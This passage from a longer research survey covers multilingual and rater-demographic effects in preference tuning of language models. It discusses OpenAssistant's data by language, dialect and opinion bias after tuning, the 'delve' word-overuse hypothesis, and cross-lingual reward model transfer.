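The project ended before it filled the gaps. Its founder, Yannic Kilcher, announced the shutdown in a video on October 24, 2023. According to the software developer Simon Willison, the organisers considered the project a success because other teams had trained models on the data, but they could no longer justify the work of running the website and moderating contributions.

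OpenAssistant's final dataset, *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, includes messages up to November 5, 2023. It contains 208,584 messages in 70,642 trees. Of these trees, 13,854 are finished and ready for training, and they contain 135,174 messages. The table shows the counts for selected languages.

| Language | First release, all messages | Second release, all messages | Second release, finished trees only |
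|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71,956 | 85,115 | 64,513 |
| Spanish | 43,061 | 47,513 | 28,199 |
| Russian | 9,089 | 15,990 | 13,935 |
| Chinese | 4,962 | 11,205 | 8,615 |
| German | 5,279 | 8,398 | 6,145 |
| French | 4,251 | 5,841 | 3,880 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 2,969 | 4,540 | 2,699 |
| Thai | 3,042 | 3,236 | 1,560 |
| Catalan | 2,260 | 2,586 | 1,283 |
| Polish | 886 | 1,510 | 435 |
| Arabic | 666 | 1,274 | 80 |
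| Korean | 1,553 | 1,635 | 24 |
| Indonesian | 115 | 669 | 12 |
| Swedish | 512 | 763 | 1 |

The full second release has 41 language tags, including Bavarian (217 messages) and Hindi (14). The finished trees cover 28 languages, only nine of which have more than 1,000 messages. Six languages (English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, German and French) account for about 93% of the finished material.

Counting only finished trees removes nearly all the Korean and Arabic messages, while Russian keeps 87% of its messages. The collection method probably explains much of this. One Korean speaker could write dozens of prompts alone, but a tree needed other Korean speakers to review the prompt, reply and rank the answers. Splitting the work into small tasks suited languages with many active volunteers, but in other languages prompts piled up unanswered. At about ten messages per tree, Korean's 24 messages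 amount to two or three conversations.

### What researchers tested across languages

Kilcher and colleagues did little to test whether the data worked equally well in different languages. In an early study, people compared a model trained on the data, based on the open model Pythia-12B, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Leaving out ties, the OpenAssistant model won 48.3% of 5,889 comparisons. Both models are long outdated, and a single win rate does not show how well the model works in Spanish or Thai. The paper's benchmark results are also mainly for English. Its sample prompts include English questions about a Haskell program, vegetarian substitutes for Parmesan and the founding of Google. Another English prompt is about Novalgin, a painkiller sold in Germany but not approved in the United States, so the person who wrote it may well have lived outside the English-speaking world.

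They also checked the moderation with Detoxify, an automatic detector of toxic language. Deleted messages had an average toxicity score of 4.6%, compared with 1.0% for those kept. This suggests that moderation removed some of the worst material, though most deleted messages were not toxic, and moderators may have deleted many for other reasons, such as factual errors.

The detector worked only in English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian, so the other 30 languages, including German, Chinese and Thai, went unchecked. Kilcher and colleagues state that the five supported languages held over 83% of the messages, although the per-language counts for the first release give about 80%. The published scores combine the five languages. English and Spanish supply almost nine-tenths of the messages in that group and Italian about 1%, so moderation could have failed completely in Italian without changing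 the averages much.

Other researchers have mostly used a few of the larger languages. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) kept 22,079 English prompts from the first release and discarded the rest, about 60% of the user messages. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (2023) used the multilingual part to study how much non-English data a model needs. For its controlled comparison, it drew 200 examples each from Spanish, Russian, German, Chinese and French. Wu and colleagues used the English, Spanish and Russian data to test whether reward models transfer between languages. Even Kilcher and colleagues used only 20 languages in the training mix for one of their own models.

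*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw et al., 2026) tests whether language models give more similar answers than people do. The test needed prompts that at least three people had answered, and the paper describes OpenAssistant's second release as the only multilingual corpus that provides them. Only 13 of the release's 28 languages had enough such prompts, and ten of those 13 are European. Thai did not qualify despite having 1,560 messages in finished trees, while Vietnamese qualified with 207. A language's total message count can therefore be a poor guide to whether it has enough data for a particular test.

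Davey and colleagues took 30 prompts per language and had 23 open models answer each one 50 times. They measured how similar two answers were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score. Answers from different people averaged 0.657, compared with 0.750 for different models and 0.857 for the same model answering repeatedly. The models also wrote longer answers, but cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap between repeated answers from one model and answers from different people.

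In every language except Basque, answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people. The Basque exception is hard to interpret because some of the smallest models produced gibberish, which made their answers look more varied than they were. The human sample is also small, with about 90 answers from a language that has only 274 messages in finished trees.

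## What English-speaking rater pools leave in a model: dialect, opinion and word choice

OpenAssistant accepted volunteers from anywhere, but its data doesn't show where they lived. In contrast, the companies building assistants in 2022 mostly hired raters in one English-speaking country and published at least a rough profile of them. Such a group might affect which kinds of English a model handles well, the opinions in its answers or the words it overuses. Researchers have found patterns in all three. It is harder to show that raters caused them, because the pretraining text, written guidelines and candidate responses in these projects were mostly in English too.

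### Who rated the early assistants

The raters for Sparrow, a question-answering chatbot from DeepMind, all lived in the UK and spoke English as a first language, and 81% were White, according to Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. In one task, they picked the best of several ways to continue a conversation. In another, they tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, such as a ban on financial advice, and then judged whether it had. Glaese and colleagues wrote 23 of these rules, drawing on published research about harmful language and advice from a company lawyer.

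Keeping the two tasks apart makes bias easier to trace. If Sparrow won't discuss pensions, the rule is probably the cause. If its answers lean towards British understatement, the comparisons are a more likely source. Even then, the raters may not be responsible, because a model wrote both sides of the conversations and the raters could choose only from what it produced.

Google collected the safety data for its chatbot LaMDA entirely in the United States. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) describe how employees and crowdworkers chatted with the model in English, sometimes trying to provoke it. Three American workers then checked each of its replies against Google's safety rules. The team tried to recruit a representative mix of Americans, but left it to later work to test whether the results would hold in other countries. Over 90% of LaMDA's pretraining text was in English,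 so any American slant in its answers could have come from that text or from the safety data.

Anthropic gave its raters more freedom, largely letting them decide what counted as helpful or harmful for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where the company accepted only workers based in the US, and from the freelancing site Upwork. Bai and colleagues had also tried workers from other countries and found the quality considerably lower in spot checks, but they made no systematic comparison. At one stage, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers chose whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, which may have excluded workers who wrote plainly about everyday problems.

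*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of development practices, reports that 68% of these raters were White, about 80% were 45 or under, and more than 70% held a degree. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe 324 US workers who tried to provoke harmful answers from Anthropic's models. Only 115 of them filled in a demographic survey, and 82% of those were White. About 50 people carried out some 80% of the attacks, but the survey was anonymous, so nobody can tell whether they resembled the rest. PRISM, a later dataset, links each choice to a description of the person who made it.

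Even a complete demographic survey may be unreliable. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), nearly half of the Mechanical Turk workers surveyed said they had lied on demographic questions.

### What changed when developers tuned open models

A finished chatbot shows the combined effect of everything that went into it. To separate the stages, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared open models before and after tuning. They tested two base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, which had learned only to predict text, and four chat models built from them: Llama 2 Chat, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr. For all but Llama 2 Chat, they could also test the version that had been through SFT but not preference tuning. The nine models each had about 7 billion parameters, and all are long outdated.

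Only Llama 2 Chat learned from human comparisons. The developers of the other three used GPT-4 to judge responses. GPT-4 may have passed on preferences from its own raters, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

The dialect test used transcripts of a word-guessing game played by Americans, Nigerians and Indians. One player gives hints about a secret word without using forbidden words, and the other guesses. Ryan and colleagues kept only the games that ended in a correct guess, cut each transcript just before that guess, and asked the model for the word.

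The base models did about equally badly in all three dialects, at around 5% for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral. SFT helped with every dialect, but most with American English. One SFT version of Mistral gained 29.3 percentage points on American games, 20.3 on Nigerian and 15.2 on Indian. Another version, OpenChat, gained 36.3, 27.9 and 20.3. The gap between dialects grew from about 1 point before tuning to as much as 17.1 points after it. Preference tuning changed much less. It produced a further significant gain for American English in Zephyr, but no significant change in Starling.

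So most of the dialect gap appeared during SFT, while the models were learning to imitate example responses and before any training on comparisons between answers. But the gap may have existed before SFT. Mistral may already have understood American English better, but a model that gets only 8% of the answers right has little room to do worse on Indian English, so the difference may have become visible only once SFT had taught it to play the game. The games were also separate conversations, so the hints may have differed in more than dialect.

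Outside English, tuning often helped. Ryan and colleagues tested nine languages, including Arabic, Bengali, Finnish and Swahili, on multiple-choice reading comprehension and on finding the answer to a question in a paragraph. In reading comprehension, the models improved in most languages and got significantly worse in none. In answer-finding, Tülu improved in six of the nine languages and Starling in most, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six.

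The likely reason is that some of the supposedly English training data wasn't English. About 13% of Tülu's SFT examples were in other languages. Most of these came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and 11,441 came from OpenAssistant. Starling's SFT data drew on several of the same sources, but Zephyr's was 99.9% English. Both models started from Mistral, so pretraining can't explain their difference. The explanation also fits the results for Bengali. All four chat models got worse at finding answers in Bengali, and only 71 of Tülu's 1.3 million SFT examples were in that language.

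For opinions, Ryan and colleagues used 245 questions from international surveys, on subjects such as politics, religion and technology. People in seven countries had answered all of them. They compared the probability a model gave to each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more closely the two Llama models matched Americans than people in three other countries. A negative number means the model was closer to the other country.

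| Compared with | Llama 2, before tuning | Llama 2 Chat, after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

Every model went from matching Nigerians more closely than Americans to matching Americans more closely. The match with Americans did not change significantly relative to the match with Germans and Australians. The shift from Nigerians to Americans was modest, and it also occurred in the three models tuned on GPT-4's judgments. A developer can therefore produce this pattern without hiring any raters for the comparisons.

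The last test examined the reward model used to train Starling. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit that could be answered with a country, such as which one has the best flag, and recorded the reward for each of 181 countries as the answer. On average, the reward model rated 99.4% of the other countries below the United States. Its ranking also closely matched Americans' opinions of countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order.

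Starling's own ranking of countries had little in common with the reward model's and closely matched those of the other models built on Mistral. Ryan and colleagues suggest that such questions rarely came up in preference tuning, so it left the opinions from pretraining largely unchanged. A bias in a reward model is therefore not enough to show that the chat model has it too.

Ryan and colleagues studied models that others had already trained, so they could not change one part of the training and keep the rest fixed. Comparing training stages shows when a pattern appears, but finding out which part of the SFT data widened the dialect gap would require training the same base model several times, for example with and without examples written by Nigerians.

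### How ChatGPT answered ten varieties of English

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, tested how a finished product replies to different varieties of English. They gave GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties, from sources such as letters, text messages and Reddit posts. For each variety they chose ten distinctive features, including vocabulary and grammar, and two reviewers counted them in the messages and the replies. Speakers of Kenyan English, for instance, can leave out an article, as in "All I wish you is happy stay". This feature appeared in 19 of the Kenyan messages and one of the replies.

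| Variety | Share retained | Features in messages | Features in replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% | 295 | 230 |
| Standard British | 72% | 291 | 210 |
| Indian | 16% | 73 | 12 |
| Nigerian | 13% | 44 | 5.5 |
| Kenyan | 10% | 90 | 9 |
| Irish | 4% | 26 | 1 |
| African American | 3% | 63 | 2 |
| Scottish | 3% | 37 | 1 |
| Singaporean | 3% | 40 | 1 |
| Jamaican | 2% | 51 | 1 |

Most of the British features that GPT-3.5 kept are also correct in American English, such as the "s" in "that helps", so its high British score doesn't mean that it answered British people in British English. Spelling is a better guide. British spelling appeared in 45% of the British messages, but its share fell by 40 percentage points in the replies, while American spelling rose by 29. In replies to Nigerian messages, American spelling rose by 43 points.

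A chatbot that replies in American English may still serve a Jamaican user well, so Fleisig and colleagues asked native speakers to rate replies to messages in their own variety on five-point scales. Compared with replies to standard American and British English, GPT-3.5's replies to the other eight varieties scored 25% worse for demeaning content, 19% worse for stereotyping, 15% worse for condescension and 9% worse for understanding the message, though raters found them about 10% more respectful. On stereotyping, however, replies to African American English scored no worse than replies to the standard varieties.

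Asking GPT-3.5 to match the user's style made some of these problems worse. Its stereotyping score rose by 9%, and its comprehension score fell by 6%. When both models imitated the user, GPT-4 did it better and understood the messages better than GPT-3.5, but its replies scored 18% higher for stereotyping. One Singaporean found the exaggerated Singlish in a reply "slightly cringeworthy", while a Nigerian was glad that ChatGPT almost sounded "like people like me".

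The ratings are not fully comparable across groups. Each group rated only replies to its own variety, so some of the gap between Jamaicans and Americans could come from how they use a five-point scale. The researchers could have checked this if every group had also rated a shared set of replies. The messages also came from different sources, with the American ones taken from Reddit and the Kenyan and Jamaican ones from personal letters. Because the recruitment site, Prolific, wasn't available in many countries, raters who spoke Kenyan or Singaporean English had to be living elsewhere.

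The study also can't show where the American default came from, since it tested only finished models. Fleisig and colleagues suspect the training text, because GPT-3.5 tended to keep more features of varieties from countries with larger populations. This evidence is indirect and relies on only eight varieties and a rough estimate of how many people might speak each one. American raters could also have rewarded American spelling, but testing that would require a base model and comparisons from raters in more than one country. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about today's chatbots.

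### Did African raters teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

The best-known claim about raters' English is that ChatGPT may have picked up the word "delve" from raters in Africa. In abstracts on PubMed, a database of medical research, "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 such words that had surged without an obvious explanation and that ChatGPT also overused, including "intricate", "underscores" and "realm". Alex Hern suggested the link to raters in the Guardian in April 2024, because companies outsource rating work to Africa, where "delve" may be more common, for instance in Nigerian English.

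This explanation is right only if a good share of ChatGPT's raters came from places like Nigeria. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that for the versions that made "delve" famous, though most of InstructGPT's contractors lived outside Africa. A 2023 Time report described Kenyan workers whom OpenAI used to make ChatGPT less toxic, but that isn't evidence about who compared the model's answers.

The hypothesis also requires "delve" to be more common in those raters' English. Juzek and Ward looked for their 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries, and found no variety in which they were especially common. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because most of the samples contain only about a million words. In a larger collection made up mostly of news and transcripts, the four forms of "delve" together appear about 4.4 times per million words.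 If Nigerians used the word twice as often, a million-word sample might contain nine examples instead of four, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

Finally, raters must prefer answers containing such words. Juzek and Ward showed 201 people in India pairs of abstracts on the same research, one with some of the 21 words and one without. The participants showed no significant preference overall. When an abstract used "delve" in its first sentence, they tended to choose the other one, possibly because they already associated the word with ChatGPT. The experiment was small, and forcing the words into an abstract may have made it read worse.

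The follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), gives better evidence that tuning is involved. The researchers gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.2 and the tuned version, Instruct, the first halves of nearly 10,000 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and had each model continue them. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in Instruct's. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than the base model, and all but one of them more often than the human authors had.

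Some training step after the base model therefore made Instruct use these words more often. Juzek and Ward think learning from preferences is the most plausible cause. But Instruct had also gone through SFT and safety training, and its SFT examples may have contained these words. Testing a version from after SFT but before preference tuning, as Ryan and colleagues did with other models, would help to decide between these explanations.

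Juzek and Ward then tested preferences again with 400 people, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. Each saw pairs of length-matched abstracts that Llama had written from the same keywords. One abstract in each pair used many of the words that tuning had made more common, and the other used few. After removing people who failed attention checks, answered too fast or completed too few items, the researchers had 4,039 choices. In 52.4% of them, people chose the abstract with more of those words.

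They report this result as highly significant, but the test they used treats every choice as independent, although each person made up to 20. Their second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs of abstracts. It gives the same estimate, with a margin of error from about 49% to 55%. That range includes an even split, so the preference may not be real.

If the preference is real, it is small, though under Rafailov and colleagues' formula, a β of 0.1 would still make the favoured version about 2.6 times as likely relative to the other. "Nuanced" became more than 80 times as common, but people chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word, perhaps because the word stood out to them.

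The experiment did not test "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every abstract containing any of the 21 notorious words so that raters would not react to the words' reputation. It also had no comparison group of British or American raters, who might have made the same choices. The Indian participants in the earlier study can't serve as that group, because they read different abstracts produced in a different way.

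The link to nationality therefore remains a conjecture. Juzek and Ward offer other explanations that also fit the evidence. Raters tend to be young, and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so tuning may have sped up an existing change. Alternatively, tired raters may, regardless of nationality, take "intricate" as a sign of quality when comparing two summaries of an unfamiliar kidney study.

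To test this directly, researchers could show the same pairs of answers to raters in Lagos, Nairobi, London and Chicago, with the same instructions and pay. Giving half of each group more time, or telling them to judge only accuracy, would show how much the task affects their choices. Repeating the test with answers from a different model would show whether the effect depends on the answers being compared. The researchers could then tune a separate copy of one base model on each group's choices and count how often each copy uses particular words. They would have to choose less well-known words than "delve", because many raters now recognise it as a sign of ChatGPT.

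## Reward models trained in one language and used in another

If raters influence a model's English, they may also influence its Spanish and Vietnamese. Few developers can afford to collect comparisons in every language their users speak, so a choice that someone in Ohio made between two English replies may help determine how a model answers someone in Lima. Wu and colleagues tested whether this kind of transfer is technically feasible. They trained reward models on people's ratings in one language, then used them, without training them further, to improve a model's responses in another.

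### Choosing Spanish summaries with German ratings

Wu and colleagues' larger experiment used Seahorse, a dataset in which people rated summaries of articles in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. Each rating marks a single summary as good or bad, without comparing it to another. They trained one reward model per language, on about 14,000 ratings for English and about 8,000 for each of the others. A second experiment, on dialogue, used the OpenAssistant volunteers' rankings in the three languages with the most data, which gave about 22,100 comparisons in English, 13,700 in Spanish and only 2,600 in Russian.

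Suppose the source language is German and the target language is Spanish. The summarising model first goes through SFT on Spanish examples, so it already writes Spanish. A reward model trained only on ratings of German summaries then either picks the best of 64 Spanish summaries (best-of-n selection) or supplies the scores for reinforcement learning. It can score Spanish summaries because it is built on a model pretrained on many languages.

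Human judges then compared the results with the output of the same model before preference tuning. These judges, self-described native or advanced speakers, covered only English and Spanish. AI judges covered the other target languages. The table shows the human win rates in percent. The dialogue columns cover only best-of-n, because reinforcement learning brought little improvement on the OpenAssistant data, as the OpenAssistant team had also found.

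| Language of the ratings | English summaries, best-of-n | Spanish summaries, best-of-n | English summaries, reinforcement learning | Spanish summaries, reinforcement learning | English dialogue | Spanish dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.0 | 64.0 | 64.4 | 64.2 | – | – |
| English | 60.9 | 67.4 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 67.6 | 52.0 |
| Spanish | 62.6 | 69.0 | 58.7 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 56.4 |
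| Russian | 51.9 | 63.4 | 61.9 | 60.6 | – | – |
| Turkish | 61.8 | 66.3 | 63.3 | 64.9 | – | – |
| Vietnamese | 52.3 | 61.2 | 66.2 | 64.7 | – | – |

Every figure is above 50%, the level that would mean no improvement. For summaries, nearly all the combinations are well above 50%, which is strong evidence that ratings transfer across languages.

The evidence that reward models transfer across languages is weaker for dialogue. The highest win rate, 71.4% from human judges, was for a Spanish-trained reward model choosing English replies, but most developers need the reverse. When an English-trained reward model chose Spanish replies, human judges gave it a win rate of only 52.0%. Each of these figures is based on about 100 comparisons, with a margin of error of up to ten points, so the English-trained model may have brought no improvement. The AI judges' results differed from the human judges'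 and from each other. Google's PaLM-2-L gave the English-trained reward model a 65.0% win rate on Spanish dialogue, and GPT-4 gave it 58.0%. GPT-4 gave the Spanish-trained model a 50.7% win rate on English dialogue, which is almost no gain.

A developer could instead translate the German ratings data into Spanish and train a Spanish reward model on the translation. Wu and colleagues tried this for all 30 pairs of different languages in the summary task, using best-of-n, with PaLM-2-L as the judge. Direct transfer had an average win rate of 58.8%, against 57.5% for translation. The difference is small, but direct transfer also takes less work, because one reward model can serve every target language.

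Translation did more damage at the SFT stage. When the summarising model was trained on English examples translated into the target language, best-of-n selection with an English-trained reward model lost to the ordinary SFT model in all five languages. In German it won only 14.4% of comparisons. Bad translation was only part of the cause, because the English examples also came from different kinds of articles, such as how-to guides in place of news. The gap narrowed when Wu and colleagues used the same source of articles for every language.

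### What the comparisons leave open

All these wins are over a model that had no preference tuning. They show that a German-trained reward model picks out better Spanish summaries than that model would otherwise produce, but not that German and Spanish speakers have the same preferences.

An SFT model might write 64 Spanish replies to the message about the cousin who wants to borrow money, some of which ramble, repeat themselves or miss the question. A reward model trained on almost anyone's ratings could filter those out, which a reader in Lima would welcome. But if the remaining replies split between refusing politely and lending what one can afford, the source raters' views on family would determine which kind she got. She would prefer either kind to a rambling reply, so the win rate would rise whichever she got.

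The two datasets also make agreement across languages likely. A good summary covers the main points of an article briefly, and Turks and Germans have little reason to differ much about that. For OpenAssistant, Kilcher and colleagues told rankers in every language to follow one set of guidelines and put their own beliefs aside, so the Spanish and English reward models learned from people applying the same rules. Wu and colleagues expect transfer to be weaker on culture-specific tasks, but they did not test any. They also tested only languages with a fair amount of training text.

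Some of what transferred may have been a preference for replies of a certain length, which would carry over to any language without any understanding of the text. In the OpenAssistant data, a rule based only on the lengths of the two replies matched the volunteers' choices in 66.1% of English comparisons and 68.1% of Spanish ones. The English-trained reward model matched them in 68.4% of comparisons in each language. The reward models had learned more than length, since their choices differed from the length rule's in over a quarter of comparisons, but they agreed with the rule far more often than chance would predict.

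### Why a foreign reward model might do better

Reward models trained on ratings in the target language, such as Spanish ratings for Spanish summaries, often did worse than those trained in another language. With best-of-n and PaLM-2-L as the judge, the foreign-language reward model did better in 17 of the 30 pairings. The average win rate was 58.8% for foreign reward models and 58.7% for own-language ones, so neither had a general advantage.

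Wu and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training data. For example, the Spanish summaries people rated as good might happen to contain the word "según" ("according to") more often than the bad ones. The Spanish reward model might then give higher scores to summaries containing "según", and a Spanish summariser trained on those scores would learn to overuse the word. A German reward model would have learned different accidental features, perhaps favouring "laut", which means much the same. But a Spanish summariser almost never writes "laut", so it can raise its score only through features that the German model learned and that apply in both languages, such as covering the main point.

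To test this, they measured how well word choice alone could predict each reward model's scores. They fitted a bag-of-words model, which uses how often each word appears in a summary but ignores word order. A fit of 1 would mean the scores depended entirely on word counts, and 0 would mean word counts didn't help at all. The fit was 0.65 when reward models scored their own language and 0.63 when they scored another.

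The difference is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence for the explanation. The gap is 0.02, and Wu and colleagues give no margin of error for it. Word counts predicted the scores almost as well in a foreign language, though if the explanation is right, word-level quirks should matter less there. A reward model may also score an unfamiliar language a little more erratically, which would lower the fit even if overfitting were the same. A close fit to word counts isn't a fault in itself, because a good summary of an article about an earthquake will tend to contain the word "earthquake".

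The paper offers two other pieces of evidence for this explanation. Reward models trained on translated ratings did slightly worse than reward models used directly across languages, although both started from the same judgments. The explanation predicts this because a model trained on translations would have quirks about target-language words, but poor translation could also cause it. Foreign reward models also beat own-language ones less often when the judge was a reward model trained on target-language ratings. The judge could have learned the same quirks as the own-language model and rewarded them, but both could also have learned what raters in that language liked.

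The win rates give mixed support. Reinforcement learning gives a model more chance to exploit quirks than best-of-n does, because it changes how the model writes. In human judgments, foreign reward models beat own-language ones in eight of ten pairings under reinforcement learning, compared with three of ten under best-of-n. GPT-4's verdicts don't show this pattern. It preferred the foreign reward models in 13 of 30 pairings under reinforcement learning and 16 of 30 under best-of-n. A direct test would be to plant a quirk, for instance by marking every Spanish summary that contains a certain harmless word as good, and then check whether the word becomes more common in Spanish summaries while summaries in other languages stay the same.

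Differences in the amount of training data may also explain some of the results. Under best-of-n, both AI judges gave the English reward model, which had learned from nearly twice as many ratings, a higher win rate than the local one in all five other languages. The human judges, however, put the Spanish reward model slightly ahead on Spanish summaries. The amount of data can't explain everything, though. The Vietnamese reward model had about 8,000 ratings and was only slightly more accurate on Vietnamese summaries than always giving the most common verdict, yet reinforcement learning with it produced the best English summaries in the human comparison. Wu and colleagues examined several possible predictors of which languages transfer well, including grammatical similarity and the amount of pretraining text, and found none that was reliable.

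### Is English the best language to train on?

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) made a stronger claim for English in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They trained reward models on 86,000 English comparisons and on machine translations of the same comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They then tested each one on RewardBench, a set of paired responses in which the better one is known, which they also machine-translated. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly, for two models with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion.

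| Test language | Llama 3B: target-language training | Llama 3B: English training | Qwen 3B: target-language training | Qwen 3B: English training | Qwen 7B: target-language training | Qwen 7B: English training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 73.3 |
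| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 70.7 |

With the smaller models, training in English gave scores 2.6 to 6.0 points higher in every language. With the 7B model, the advantage shrank to about a point and reversed in Spanish. Today's models are far larger than these, so the English advantage may no longer exist.

The averages also combine very different kinds of question. On the Chinese reasoning questions, which cover mathematics and programming, the English-trained Llama scored 79.3% and the Chinese-trained one 52.6%. On ordinary Chinese chat, the English-trained model scored 54.7% and the Chinese-trained one 68.7%. Random guessing would score 50%. Both Qwen models had the same weakness in Chinese chat. English training did somewhat better on a set of harder chat questions, but much of its overall advantage comes from questions that have a correct answer in any language.

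This comparison is also weak evidence about the value of native data, because none of the Korean or Chinese training data was native. More than half of the pool of training comparisons consisted of model-written responses scored by another reward model. The Korean version contained the same judgments, plus any translation errors. Training on English may therefore have worked better than training on Korean only because the English data was the original and the Korean data was a translation.

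Hong and colleagues argue instead that the original model's internal representations already capture useful differences between languages and tasks, and that training in languages other than English damages them. They gave each reward model the same passages in five languages and measured how similar its representations of them were. English training left the representations closest to those of the original model, while Korean training changed them most, making those for the five languages more alike. This explanation could be right, but the study only observed changed representations and lower scores together. It did not alter one to see its effect on the other, and noisy translated data might cause both.

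Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, found the opposite with a different source of preferences. They translated answers that Reddit users had preferred on three forums, about law, science and simple explanations, into Korean, Thai and Chinese. A reward model trained on the translations matched or beat an English-trained one in all nine combinations of forum and language, with an average accuracy of about 66% against 62%. They could close this gap without target-language preferences by adding unlabelled text in the target language and training the model to represent both languages the same way. Here too, the translated preferences were those of English-speaking Reddit users, not of people who speak the target languages natively.

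How well an English-trained reward model judges replies in other languages also depends on how the prompt and reply are presented. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a model tuned with DPO in English. Such a model can also serve as a reward model, by scoring a reply on how much more probable it became after tuning. They tested three ways of scoring replies in Spanish, Russian, German and French, and compared the rankings with GPT-4o's. Scoring the reply with the prompt in the same language agreed with GPT-4o 56% of the time on average. Translating the reply into English first lowered agreement to 47%, which is worse than guessing. The best method, at 65%, kept the reply in its original language and paired it with the English version of the prompt, plus an instruction to answer in the target language. These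 figures are rough because there were only 100 pairs per language.

### Reducing toxic language in 17 languages with English data

Training in English works well in other languages when the aim is to avoid toxic output, which is a narrower aim than giving good answers. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, applied DPO to six models using 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of a text. They then gave each model openings in 17 languages that were likely to elicit toxic text, and generated 25 continuations of each opening. Perspective API, an automatic detector, scored the continuations. The table shows the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation.

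| Model | Before English tuning | After English tuning |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23, 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less relative to their starting points, probably because Li and colleagues adjusted less than 2% of those models' parameters to save computing power but retrained the two smallest models in full. Tuning also made the text somewhat less fluent by the study's measure, and the larger Llama and Aya models became more repetitive.

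To find out why English data had this effect, Li and colleagues examined the neurons in mGPT, which number in the thousands in each layer. A neuron becomes active when the text so far matches a certain pattern, and it then makes a particular group of words more likely to come next. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on English comments to find the internal direction that corresponds to toxicity, then selected the 100 neurons whose output was closest to it. Of these, 36 were active when the model continued the English test prompts, and they promoted words from many languages. One neuron, for instance, raised the probability of sexual terms in English, Russian, Italian and French.

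They then turned down those 36 neurons, out of 196,608 in the model, which cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on the detector's scale of 0 to 1. Turning up four of them made the model complete harmless openings such as "I want to" with obscenities in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. DPO had made the same neurons less active in every language. Changing the neurons changed the output, which is much better evidence than a correlation. It shows that English tuning can work in other languages by acting on parts of the model that several languages share.

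The mechanism also explains where transfer was weakest. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least pretraining text in mGPT. Li and colleagues checked how well the model's internal representations could match a sentence to its English translation, and toxicity fell more in languages with better matches (a correlation of 0.73).

Swear-word neurons are a fairly easy case for transfer between languages, however. Some of the test prompts were written to draw out insults specific to one culture, but Li and colleagues did not analyse these separately. A remark about someone's caste or village may contain no word that an English speaker would recognise as toxic, so a model may not learn to avoid it from the English pairs. Li and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which training a model to refuse malicious requests transferred poorly between languages, so success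 with toxic wording doesn't extend to safety in general.

### Adding more languages to the training data

English preference data may be enough to improve a model's performance in other languages without being the best choice. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) compared preference data in one, five and 23 languages. They started from Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model that had been through SFT in all 23 languages but no preference tuning. They tuned it with DPO and with RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a reward model scores new responses during training.

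GPT-4-Turbo compared the results with the original model and could declare a tie, so a win rate below 50% can still be a gain. For example, the model trained with DPO on English alone won 43.3% of comparisons and lost 40.6%. The table gives wins minus losses in percentage points.

| Training data | DPO, all 23 languages | DPO, languages not in the training data | RLOO, all 23 languages | RLOO, languages not in the training data |
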